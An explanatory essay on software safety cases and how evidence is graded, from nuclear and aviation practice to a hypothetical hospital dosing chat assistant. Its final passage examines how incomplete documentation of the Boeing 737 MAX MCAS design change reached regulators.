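# Evidence about software behaviour in safety cases, and why test results may not hold in a live service

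## Safety cases and five kinds of fact about software

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases, usually because a regulator will not let the system run without one. Under a much-quoted definition in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995), the documents must make "a convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately safe" for its application and environment. A tram braking system therefore needs a new safety case before it can be considered adequately safe for a high-speed train. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the argument may concern a property other than safety, such as security or reliability.

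A claim that software behaves safely can rest on five different kinds of fact: what the design documents specify, what the program text contains, what happened in a test, what the running service does, and what the user sees. Evidence for one kind supports conclusions about the others only with further premises, which are easy to overlook.

### From reactors to software

According to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for plant designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. These early cases were prose accounts of the design and the reasons for it. A change in legal thinking and a series of disasters spread the idea to other industries. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk is responsible for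 controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. The release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led the European Community to require safety reports from hazardous sites.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations followed in 1992. Rushby reports that reportable accidents offshore in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but other things changed in the industry over those years, so safety cases may not account for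 all of the fall. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, find little empirical evidence of what safety cases deliver. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, take seriously the long-standing complaint that some organisations treat the safety case as a paperwork exercise and manage safety worse as a result.

Safety cases began to deal with software in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers working on its safety case found no good way to fit a computer into the narrative. They could estimate a pump's failure rate by counting failures as pumps wore out, but software does not wear out and, as Bishop and Bloomfield write, all its faults are design faults. The engineers therefore required an explicit argument explaining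 how the evidence met the safety goals. This argument could still be hard to find. Rushby quotes three researchers who wrote in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could see the reasoning. During the 1990s, people increasingly expected the argument itself to have a clear structure.

Civil aviation took a different approach. Its guideline for airborne software, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives that developers of the most critical software must meet (fewer for less critical software), but doesn't explicitly explain the reasons for them. Rushby thinks there is probably a sound argument behind the list, and the safety record of airliners is a good reason to agree. But that record comes from particular kinds of system and particular methods, and it becomes weaker evidence as either changes.

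Healthcare is in a similar position with AI. Two English standards, both from 2009, require clinical risk management from the makers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and from the hospitals and other organisations that deploy them (DCB0160). In 2026 the health service opened a consultation on both, and NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI and machine learning. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write their own safety cases.

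### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shutdown system acts within two seconds". Evidence is the material that bears on the claim, including test logs, analyses, inspection reports and operating records. The argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence establishes the claim. According to ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a technical specification on assurance cases for health software, a case needs both evidence and an argument, since otherwise the argument would be unfounded or the evidence unexplained.

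In a real case the steps form a hierarchy. In Rushby's example, engineers who want to show that an aircraft component is safe might split the claim by operating mode, arguing that it is safe in the air, on the ground, and in the transition between the two. Each subclaim needs its own evidence. The split also needs the assumption that the aircraft has no other modes, which is easy to leave unwritten. If there is another mode, the component can be dangerous in it even when all three subclaims are true.

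Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish three kinds of argument that can support the individual steps. Deterministic arguments include proofs that two communicating programs can never lock each other up, probabilistic arguments combine failure rates into an estimate, and qualitative arguments appeal to things like compliance with a design standard. Most real cases mix them, and most are inductive overall, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby proposes that every step from subclaims to a higher claim should be strictly deductive, so that the only doubt is about how well the evidence supports the lowest subclaims, which engineers would need some way to grade. He admits that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible in practice. One clear advantage is that an engineer who wants to get from "the software passed its tests" to "the software is safe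 in service" would have to write down the missing premises as subclaims and find evidence for each.

Two notations for drawing such arguments are widely used. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, rectangles called goals state the claims, parallelograms called strategies give the reasoning that links them, and circles called solutions refer to the evidence. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, has nodes for claims, arguments and evidence. In Rushby's comparison, it puts more weight than GSN on the written justification of each step. Neither notation makes an argument good, and *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) explicitly states that using GSN does not establish the truth of what it depicts.

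### A hospital chat assistant

Suppose a hospital gives the nurses and doctors on its children's wards a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. The hospital claims that the assistant never recommends a child's dose above the limit in the formulary, the hospital's list of approved medicines and how to give them. For one syrup, the limit for a single dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a child who weighs 12 kg may have at most 120 mg at a time.

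The assistant is a machine-learning service built around a set of weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that a training process adjusted little by little until the model became good at predicting text. No programmer chose them individually, and nobody can find the dosing rule by reading through them, as one could with a program. The inference software is ordinary code that converts a question into numbers, combines these with the weights, and produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hardware, mostly graphics processors in a data centre, does the arithmetic. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the hospital places ahead of every conversation, and here it includes the rule about doses. The interface is the app on the ward's tablets, which takes in the question and displays the answer. The hospital has also added a dose check, a short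 conventional program that inspects each reply before it goes to the tablet. The product layer is everything between the model and the user: the system prompt, the default settings, the handling of earlier messages, filters like the dose check, any tools, and the interface.

In a conventional dosing calculator, the rule is in the code, where a pharmacist who can program can find it. The assistant's code contains no such rule outside the dose check. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, written *p*(token | context; *w*), where *w* is the weights and the context is all the text so far, including the system prompt. The inference software fixes the general form of *p*, but whether "120 mg" is more likely than "1,200 mg" after a given question depends on *w* and the context. The same code can therefore give different medical advice when it runs with different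 weights.

The output can vary even when the weights and the question stay the same. Many services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a repeated question can get a different answer. Rounding can also change the output. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different probabilities. This usually makes no difference to the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

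### Five kinds of fact

Facts about software can be divided into documented design, source code, tested behaviour, deployed behaviour and user-visible behaviour. No single standard uses this five-way division, but it follows distinctions that engineers already make. Rushby describes critical software in levels, from requirements through specifications to executable code, with evidence that the levels agree. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, list analysis, testing and field experience as separate sources of evidence. ISO's list of things that can go wrong with health software has separate entries for design flaws, coding errors, incorrect configuration and improper use.

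Documented design is what the specifications, manuals, model cards (the information sheets that developers publish with a model) and other documents state about the system. For the assistant, the central document is a specification that requires the dose check to compare every dose for a patient under 18 with the formulary limit. The evidence would be the specification itself, a pharmacist's signed review of it, and a table that links each known hazard to the requirement meant to control it. The code can still be wrong when all these documents are in order. If a programmer types "age < 12" where the specification has 18, the software will check every fourteen-year-old's dose against the adult limits. The specification can also contain mistakes, which code that follows it will reproduce. Rushby notes that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software,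 but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented.

The source code is the human-readable program, as distinct from the executable that a compiler builds from it and, in machine learning, from the weights. In the hospital it comprises the dose check, the scripts that assemble the prompt, and the inference software. Evidence about it could include a second programmer's review, static analysis (automatic inspection of the program text without running it), or a mathematical proof that the dose check never approves a number above the limit. Suppose the hospital has corrected the age error and has such a proof. A tester asks about the 12 kg child, and the model outputs a suggested dose of two and a half spoonfuls of the syrup, which is 150 mg at 60 mg a spoonful. The check searches for figures followed by "mg", finds none, and lets the reply through. The proof is still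 correct, because it covers only the numbers that the check finds.

Tested behaviour is what an identified version did on particular inputs in a particular test environment. The evidence is a log of the version numbers for the weights and the software, the settings, the questions, the replies, and how the testers marked them. Suppose the hospital deals with the spoonfuls, puts 2,000 questions to the new version and finds no dose over the limit. That result will remain true whatever happens later, but it can still be a poor guide to the wards. If every test question gave the child's weight, the test did not cover cases where a nurse types only the age and the model assumes an average weight for a small child. If such questions make up 5% of live use and 2% of them get an excessive dose, one live reply in a thousand breaks the limit, even though none did in the test. In Bishop and Bloomfield's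 account of software failure, the failure rate depends on both the faults in the program and the operational profile, meaning the kinds of input the system receives and how often each occurs. The inference from test results to a claim about the live service, called transfer here, has to deal with this and several other differences between the test and the ward.

Deployed behaviour is what the running service does on live requests, on its real hardware and in its real configuration. The hospital's evidence would include logs of live questions and replies, pharmacists' checks on a sample of them, incident reports, and a record of which version was running when. This evidence bears more directly on the claim than a test log does, but it is harder to interpret because live questions don't come with correct answers to compare against. It also covers only past use, so a claim about next month must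 also assume that neither the service nor the way staff use it will change much. Logs of replies can also miss display errors. For example, when asked about the 12 kg child, the service returns "360 mg a day, in three doses of 120 mg". The tablet's preview has room for only the first few words and displays "360 mg", so the nurse sees three times the single-dose limit even though the log records a correct answer.

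User-visible behaviour is what reaches the person after prompts, defaults, memory, filters and interface have acted. Server logs cannot establish it, so the hospital would need screenshots from the tablets in use, or an observer beside nurses as they work. Even perfect results would not show that the child is safe, since a nurse can misread a correct dose or draw up the wrong volume. Bishop and colleagues hold that nobody can call a component safe or unsafe in isolation, because safety depends on the context in which it operates. Rushby similarly distinguishes software cases, whose top claim is generally that the program meets its requirements, from system cases, whose top claim is safety. The hospital's claim about doses belongs in a software case. A child with failing kidneys may be harmed by a dose well within the formulary limit, and to rule that out the hospital also needs evidence about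 its formulary and its prescribing.

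## How safety engineers grade evidence

The hospital in the example could collect a pharmacist's signature on the specification, a proof about the dose check, the log of 2,000 test questions and a year of records from the wards. Some of these items support the safety case more than others, and an assessor deciding whether to accept it needs a way to judge how much each one adds. Engineers have tried sorting evidence by its role in the argument, grading the process that produced the software, awarding points, and calculating with probabilities.

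### Direct, backing and reinforcement evidence

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly first classify evidence by its role. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. In one of their examples, a component must deliver its output before a deadline, and direct evidence would be an analysis of its worst-case execution time, the longest that the code can take to run. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for instance that the engineers analysed the version they delivered and were competent to do so. Reinforcement evidence, such as the safety record of systems already in service, lets developers claim a higher integrity (a lower rate of failure) than the direct evidence alone could support.

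For the hospital, the replies to the 2,000 questions are direct evidence. The record of which version produced them and the qualifications of the pharmacists who marked them are backing evidence. If nobody had asked the assistant any questions, the pharmacists' qualifications would not matter. Weaver and colleagues therefore normally want both direct and backing evidence for every goal at the bottom of the argument, and reinforcement only where the other two are not strong enough.

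Whether evidence counts as direct also depends on the claim. The 2,000 replies are direct evidence of how the assistant behaved in the test. Using them to support a claim about the wards requires the further premises needed to apply test results to the live service. Weaver and colleagues allow for this by treating relevance (how directly the evidence addresses the goal) as a matter of degree.

Their second measure, coverage, is the proportion of the goal that the evidence addresses. If a component depends on four resources, such as buffers and device registers, and an analysis deals with two of them, the analysis has 50% coverage. A second analysis with 50% coverage brings the total to 100% only if it deals with the other two. Developers therefore need a list of everything that could cause the failure before they can calculate coverage.

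The third measure is independence. Two methods are conceptually independent if they rest on different theories. Static analysis and testing meet this definition because only testing runs the program. Two methods are mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory by different means, as when engineers run tests on both a development computer and the real hardware. Weaver and colleagues value conceptual independence more. But static analysis and testing can still fail together if both rely on the same faulty diagram of the paths through the program.

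For a safety-critical goal, they ask for at least two items of evidence that are conceptually independent and preferably mechanistically independent too. They argue that one item is enough for a less critical goal, because several such goals would have to fail before a hazard arose. That is reasonable as long as a single mistake cannot make several of these goals fail at once.

The kind of failure also affects which evidence is useful. Software can omit an output, produce an unrequested one, deliver it too early or too late, or get the value wrong. In each case the developer can argue that the failure cannot happen, that it is rare enough, or that the system will detect and handle it. For a late output, static analysis of the code and its scheduling might support the claim that the failure cannot happen. The claim that it is rare enough would need tests and an analysis of how often each kind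 of input occurs. The claim that the system will handle it might rely on a watchdog timer, which triggers a response when the program takes too long, and on some evidence that the timer will not be triggered very often.

An excessive dose in the assistant's reply is a failure of value. Nobody has a practical method for proving that a large language model will never produce one, so the hospital has to argue that excessive doses are rare and that the dose check will catch them. The classification helps the hospital identify what evidence to look for, but not how much is enough.

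### Levels that grade the development process

Most software safety standards set how much evidence is enough by assigning the software a level and listing what developers must do to meet it. In civil aviation, DO-178C has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic failure of the aircraft, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. All 71 objectives apply only at level A, while level D has 26 and level E has none. At level A, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If the code contains a decision such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and the brakes are on", the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

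IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million. The highest corresponds to between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The standard also recommends software techniques for each level, more strongly as the level rises. Nobody can test a program for 100 million hours before release, so in practice developers claim a level by applying the techniques. DO-178C does not require this inference from techniques to a failure rate, since it does not assign failure rates to its software levels.

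The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, have seven evaluation assurance levels. At the lowest level, evaluators check that the product's functions work as described, and at the highest they expect a formally verified design. The level describes how rigorously the developers and evaluators worked, so a product at level 4 may offer fewer protections than one at level 2.

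Weaver and colleagues object that a well-run process is weak evidence about the software it produces. The developer applies the techniques for a level, the assessor checks that it has done so, and both accept that the software is as safe as the level requires, even though nobody may have measured how often it fails. Experience in service may not show whether they are right, because investigators find software failures hard to detect in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low. Weaver and colleagues cite a static analysis of safety-critical software on the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft as some evidence that software from such a process does not always reach the required level of assurance.

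They have a similar doubt about MC/DC, which does not refer to hazards. If the danger is that the program omits an output, engineers need to know whether any path through the code skips the relevant function, or whether the scheduler might never run the component. A coverage figure for the whole program may not show this. Process levels also present a practical difficulty, because they suit new software written by conventional means. Someone who buys a finished product cannot change how its makers wrote it and may not be able to find out how they did. The hospital would face this problem if it bought its model from an outside developer.

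Defenders of process levels can point to the safety record of airliners, which would be surprising if the standards did nothing. But in 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth, and Australian investigators traced the upset to a software error in the unit that supplies the aircraft's speed and motion data. The record also doesn't show which of the 71 objectives matter, or how much experienced companies and cautious design contributed to it. Still, the York scheme had no comparable record when Weaver and colleagues proposed it, and they called for it to be validated. A fixed list also makes it harder for a supplier to submit only favourable evidence.

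The two approaches are compatible, since compliance with a process standard can serve as backing evidence. For example, the requirements for British military aircraft quoted in a Military Aviation Authority notice of proposed amendments (MAA, 2015) accept DO-178C as a means of assuring airborne software when a documented and auditable safety case supports it. Backing seems the best use of process evidence. It can make test results more believable and cover faults that tests are unlikely to reach, but an argument based only on process evidence includes no observation of the software.

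### Points for off-the-shelf air traffic equipment

An early version of the York ideas went into SW 01, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules for software in air traffic services. SW 01 sets objectives and leaves providers to show how they have met them. Providers agreed with the principles but were unsure what would count as a satisfactory argument. The Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) therefore gave them template arguments and tables for scoring evidence. COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) equipment here means standard products such as modems and network switches.

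The points apply only to evidence that the equipment satisfies its safety requirements. Other objectives have separate arguments, including configuration consistency, which requires all the evidence to relate to the version in operation. For each safety requirement, the provider needs 100 functional points and 100 integrity points. Functional points come from a factory or site test that exercises every functional safety requirement. Integrity points are for evidence that the equipment will rarely break the requirement over long periods, and providers can combine them from several sources.

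The requirement must be specific enough to test. The regulator rejects a limit on the "corruption" of radar data, because testers would not know what to look for. It prefers a limit on how often the radar processor reports a position that is wrong by more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles.

One set of tables covers failure limits no stricter than 1 in 10,000 per hour, and another covers limits down to 1 in 100,000 per hour. In the stricter set, a factory acceptance test earns 10 integrity points and a site acceptance test another 10. A soak test, in which the equipment runs without a reset on simulated normal inputs and then must pass a functional test, earns 30 points for a week, 35 for two weeks and 40 for a month. Use of the equipment in staff training can add up to 20, and the supplier's own system tests up to 40. Together these could earn 120 points, but the provider may claim at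 most 75. The other 25 must come from service elsewhere, the supplier's experience, or the design and development of the product.

Safety engineers can give the most credit to evidence from service elsewhere, depending on how closely the equipment used there matches the equipment the provider wants to install. A system-year is one unit running for one year.

| Equipment with faultless service | 1 system-year | 5 system-years | 10 system-years |
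|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same system, same platform | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Earlier version, same platform, at least 95% of code unchanged | 10 | 30 | 65 |
| Same system, similar platform, all application code unchanged | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Same system, previous platform, at least 95% of application code unchanged | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Similar system from the same supplier, at least 5% of code re-used | 0 | 0 | 5 |

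"Platform" means the operating system and hardware. A provider can claim only one entry from the table. For the first four rows, the provider must also identify the exact build, list the failures that users observed, and show that the equipment worked in a similar environment. Any failure that breaks the safety requirement rules out the claim.

Suppose an airport wants to install a radio link with a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 hours. The link passes a factory test (10 points), a site test (10) and a one-month soak test (40), for a total of 60. Another airport has used the same version on the same platform for five system-years without a relevant failure, so the provider adds 40 and reaches exactly the 100 points needed. If the other airport used an earlier version, that experience earns only 30 points and the total is 90, which is not enough without other evidence.

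The provider could recover the missing 10 points by using the link in staff training for a week, by showing that the supplier has ten years' experience in air traffic control, or by showing that the supplier followed a development process to a level below the recommended one. The week of training would at least exercise the new version, whereas the supplier's experience gives little information about the code that changed.

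Equipment can pass with much less testing and service if its supplier scores well. A site test (10 points), a one-week soak test (30) and one system-year of service (10) make 50 points. Highly expert supplier staff add 20 and a development process above the recommended level adds 30, so the equipment passes with 100. It has had a quarter of the soak testing and a fifth of the service of the radio link that scored only 90. Half its points come from facts about the supplier, which Weaver and colleagues would mostly class as backing.

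Some of the discounts in the table are also odd. After one system-year, an earlier version earns as many points as the current one, and after ten it earns about four-fifths as many. Moving the same application code to a similar platform reduces the points by 60%, regardless of the length of service. The Civil Aviation Authority may have had good practical reasons for treating a change of platform as more serious than a change of code, but it does not give them. A small edit to the code can do more damage than a faster processor. For a service built on a trained model, the 95% rule would be useless as it stands, because the developers can replace all the weights and leave 100% of the code unchanged.

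A score of 100 also means less than it may appear to. The regulator explains why with illustrative figures. Suppose that, after allowing for other safeguards, equipment that failed once in 100 hours would be just tolerable. A provider that was certain of the failure rate could set the limit there. Because it cannot be certain, it sets the limit a thousand times stricter, at one failure in 100,000 hours, and accepts low confidence that the equipment meets it, since the margin allows for the doubt. Ten system-years is only 87,600 hours, less than the average time between failures for equipment exactly at the limit.

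The change in points between the looser and the stricter limit is hard to justify in detail. Under the stricter limit, each test earns between a third and a half fewer points, but the points for service, supplier and design stay the same, even though a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as long to observe.

The scheme's arguments hold only for simple equipment. Testers who see only the inputs and outputs cannot know how many internal states the software has, so they cannot know how many the tests missed. The regulator lets providers assume that the soak or supplier tests cover enough of these states, provided that the equipment is simple and staff watch it closely when it enters service. It considers this assumption much more credible for a radio than for a subsystem on a general-purpose computer, and not credible for a cluster of PCs. It concedes that its arguments rule out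 voice switches and radar data processors, but says it will still let providers use the guidance for such equipment. A language model running on a data centre full of graphics processors is much more complex than any of these systems.

The guidance is still in force. The Civil Aviation Authority lists version 3 of its *Acceptable Means of Compliance to CAP 670 SW 01* (2010), dated March 2010, as current, and SW 01 remains part of its *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). The guidance still contains the points, although they were supposed to be only a first stage. Its roadmap scheduled a more objective second stage for 2010 and, at some later date, a "fully objective" scheme that would comply with European law. One of the laws this scheme was meant to comply with, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), has since been repealed.

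*AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers software that cannot go through the usual assurance processes, including off-the-shelf products. It calls for other ways to gain sufficient confidence. Where these fall short, it calls for measures to reduce the impact of failures, and suggests architecture, existing service experience and monitoring.

### Likelihood ratios

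Points leave open what it is that the evidence has 40 of. Probability theory offers a more definite measure, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true than if it is false:

LR = P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

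An assessor might need to judge the claim that the hospital's dose check recognises every way the assistant writes a dose. A tester invents 50 replies with excessive doses in various wordings, and the check stops them all. If the claim is true, the probability of this result might be 0.9, because the test itself could contain a mistake. If the claim is false, the probability might be 0.3, because the test could miss the wordings that the check doesn't recognise. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the assessor began with even odds, they should now think the claim three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 75%.

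Suppose the evidence is a certificate that the programmers attended a course on medical software. The probability that they hold one might be 0.9 if the check is sound and 0.8 if it has a gap, because most programmers in the field take the course. The ratio is 1.125, so the certificate raises a 50% probability that the check is sound to only 53%. This example illustrates the objection that process evidence accompanies most bad products as well as most good ones.

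The ratio also separates the strength of the evidence from the assessor's earlier opinion. An assessor who was 95% sure of the dose check before seeing the certificate would be 95.5% sure afterwards. A report that "reviewers are more than 95% confident after examining the evidence" would be true, but the reviewers would have had nearly all of that confidence before examining it.

Philosophers quantify this kind of support with confirmation measures. One, associated with the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which in base 10 is 0.48 for the test and 0.05 for the certificate. Another, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, so it ranges from −1 to 1. It gives 0.5 for the test and 0.06 for the certificate. Both measures are zero when the evidence is equally probable either way.

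Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases that they have developed since 2020. The method separates two claims that engineers often confuse. The first is about what somebody measured, here that the check stopped all 50 replies. The second, the useful claim, is that the check recognises every way of writing a dose. A confirmation measure helps assessors judge how well the evidence supports the useful claim. When the support is strong enough, they accept the claim, and the argument above it should then be deductive as far as possible. This provides the grading that Rushby's earlier proposal for deductive safety cases needed. Assessors do not have to use figures and can grade the support with words such as "likely" and "very unlikely".

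Good's measure also shows when adding points makes sense. Likelihood ratios multiply when the items of evidence are independent, so their logarithms add. A points table would be sound if the items were independent and each entry were proportional to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Nobody derived the British table's points this way, although some of them look as if they could fit. Ten years of faultless service earn twice as many points as five, as they should if each year is equally informative. A one-month soak test earns only a third more than a one-week test, which would make sense if the simulated inputs soon stop revealing anything new. The Civil Aviation Authority calls both the weightings and the allocation of points subjective, and says they reflect experience and good practice as of 2005.

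### The dispute over numbers

The numbers in the dose-check example were guesses, and the result depends heavily on the hardest one, the probability that the test would pass if the claim were false. If that probability is 0.3, the assessor ends up 75% sure. At 0.15 the assessor would be 86% sure, and at 0.6 only 60%. To estimate the probability, someone has to think of gaps the check might have and ask whether the 50 replies would expose them. Doing this is very useful, but a final figure of 75% doesn't show how rough the estimate was. The points table has the same weakness, since nobody could show that equipment with 100 points is safer than equipment with 90.

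A regulator still has to set a threshold, and the British scheme at least sets the same one for everyone. Its roadmap lists a "level playing field" across the industry as one aim of the first stage. An arbitrary threshold can be fair in this sense, as long as nobody mistakes the score for a measurement.

Combining test results causes a different problem, because the tests may not be independent. Suppose the hospital's tester writes another 50 replies and the dose check stops these too. If the second test is independent of the first, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 9 and the assessor should be 90% sure. But the same person wrote both sets and may never have thought of doses in spoonfuls. If the check has a gap that the first set missed, the second set will probably miss it too. If the probability that it does is 0.9, the second test has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the assessor should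 still be 75% sure, rather than the 90% that comes from multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent.

The points scheme partly protects against this by capping the points for tests, so a provider cannot reach 100 by adding similar tests, and by allowing only one claim for field service. Within the caps, however, a soak test and a supplier's test earn the same points whether or not they use the same simulated inputs. Weaver and colleagues' scheme handles this better because the assessor has to ask what the two items have in common.

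A score can also leave out contrary evidence, which may be the most important information about the equipment. Suppose equipment has already failed in service in a way that breaks the safety requirement. Under the British scheme, the provider can claim no points for that service, but it can still claim 75 for tests and 25 for a development process at the recommended level. The total is 100, because no entry in the tables subtracts points. A sentence in the template, in which the provider agrees that the assurance is sufficient, should stop it from making this claim. According to a footnote, agreeing to that sentence amounts to formally stating that no contrary evidence invalidates the argument.

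Likelihood ratios can represent such evidence. If a nurse finds one excessive dose that the check let through, the claim that the check recognises every wording is false. The ratio is zero, and no number of successful tests can outweigh it. But the calculation includes only the evidence people enter, and people building a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice and proposes a process in which engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. In Assurance 2.0, engineers similarly search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A dose written in spoonfuls would be a defeater for the claim about the dose check.

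Some researchers want to go further and calculate confidence in the whole case. Herd et al. (2024) use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. An assessor with strong evidence on both sides and an assessor with no evidence can both put a claim at 50%, but in subjective logic the second has far more uncertainty. The method starts from a contract, which states what a component will do as long as certain assumptions hold. One part of the argument covers whether the assumptions are sufficient, and another covers what happens if the system violates them. The researchers enter opinions based on quantitative and qualitative evidence, then use the rules of the logic to combine them into an opinion about the top claim. They illustrate the method with a simple traffic sign classifier.

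In a 2017 review of proposals for quantifying confidence, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA argued that an illustration can show that a method gives a plausible answer once, but not that people should rely on it. They found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practitioners' hands, and constructed cases in which the calculations gave implausible ones. Subjective logic represents uncertainty more faithfully than a single probability, but it still depends on the opinions that people enter and on whether the argument's structure is right. For example, if the argument omits an operating mode, the calculation will omit it too.

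The alternative is to explain the confidence in words. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose two linked documents. The safety argument covers the hazards and how the system controls them, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument's structure and evidence. For the hospital, the safety argument would cite the test of the dose check. The confidence argument would explain who chose the wordings, what they could have missed and why a second tester worked without seeing the first set. An assessor can challenge each of these statements more easily than a score of 90. But two assessors may disagree about whether the same argument is good enough.

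Rough likelihood ratios are probably most useful before anyone has collected the evidence. For example, the hospital could spend a week of a pharmacist's time on a third set of invented replies or on a sample of real ones from the wards. Even without exact figures, the pharmacist can see that a faulty check that passed two invented sets would probably pass a third, and that it is more likely to miss an error in the real replies, where the assistant has written the doses in its own words.

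## What design documents and source code can establish

The hospital can gather a good deal of evidence before anyone asks the assistant a question. It has its own specification and the documents that came with the model, and its programmers can read the dose check's code. None of this involves running the software, so the hospital also needs a reason to think the running software matches what its staff have read.

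A design document is evidence of what its authors intended. It is evidence of how the software behaves only if the builders followed it and somebody revised it whenever the design changed.

### The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (when its wings meet the air at a steep angle). To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

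According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, the original design let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6° at a time, out of a physical maximum of 4.2°. After flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more movement at low speeds, Boeing raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5° in 2016. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots used their electric trim switches, so the movements could add up. With the higher limit, it would take two uncorrected activations rather than seven to move the stabilizer to its physical maximum.

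Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment, sent an updated system description to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change. But it did not update the stabilizer's system safety assessment, which still gave the original, smaller movement. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

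The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) later compiled a timeline of the certification. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data FAA* (2020) reports that key certification engineers, and the officials who approved the level of pilot training, told the inspector general's investigators they had not known about the change. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that Boeing submitted no documents to the FAA detailing the change. This seems to conflict with KNKT's account of the updated system description, unless the inspector general meant only the formal certification documents, as AIN reports.

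The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that FAA technical staff could not have learned MCAS's inputs or the limits of its authority from the documents Boeing submitted for certification. Many of the MAX documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The panel believed that if the staff had known the details, the FAA would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

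However, updating the safety assessment might not have been enough. Boeing reconsidered the hazard after raising the limit and kept its rating of "major", which did not require the more rigorous failure analyses. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how thorough this review was. One passage says that Boeing evaluated the full low-speed movement in a simulator, and another says that it never simulated 2.5°.

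The rating also depended on how quickly pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27° per second, so it reached the old limit in just over two seconds. Most pilots would not have reacted by then, so their response time made little difference to how far the stabilizer moved. Reaching the new limit took more than nine seconds, which made response time much more important. JATR reports that Boeing assumed a response within about four seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the first activation lasted ten seconds before the captain used the trim switch. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop it.

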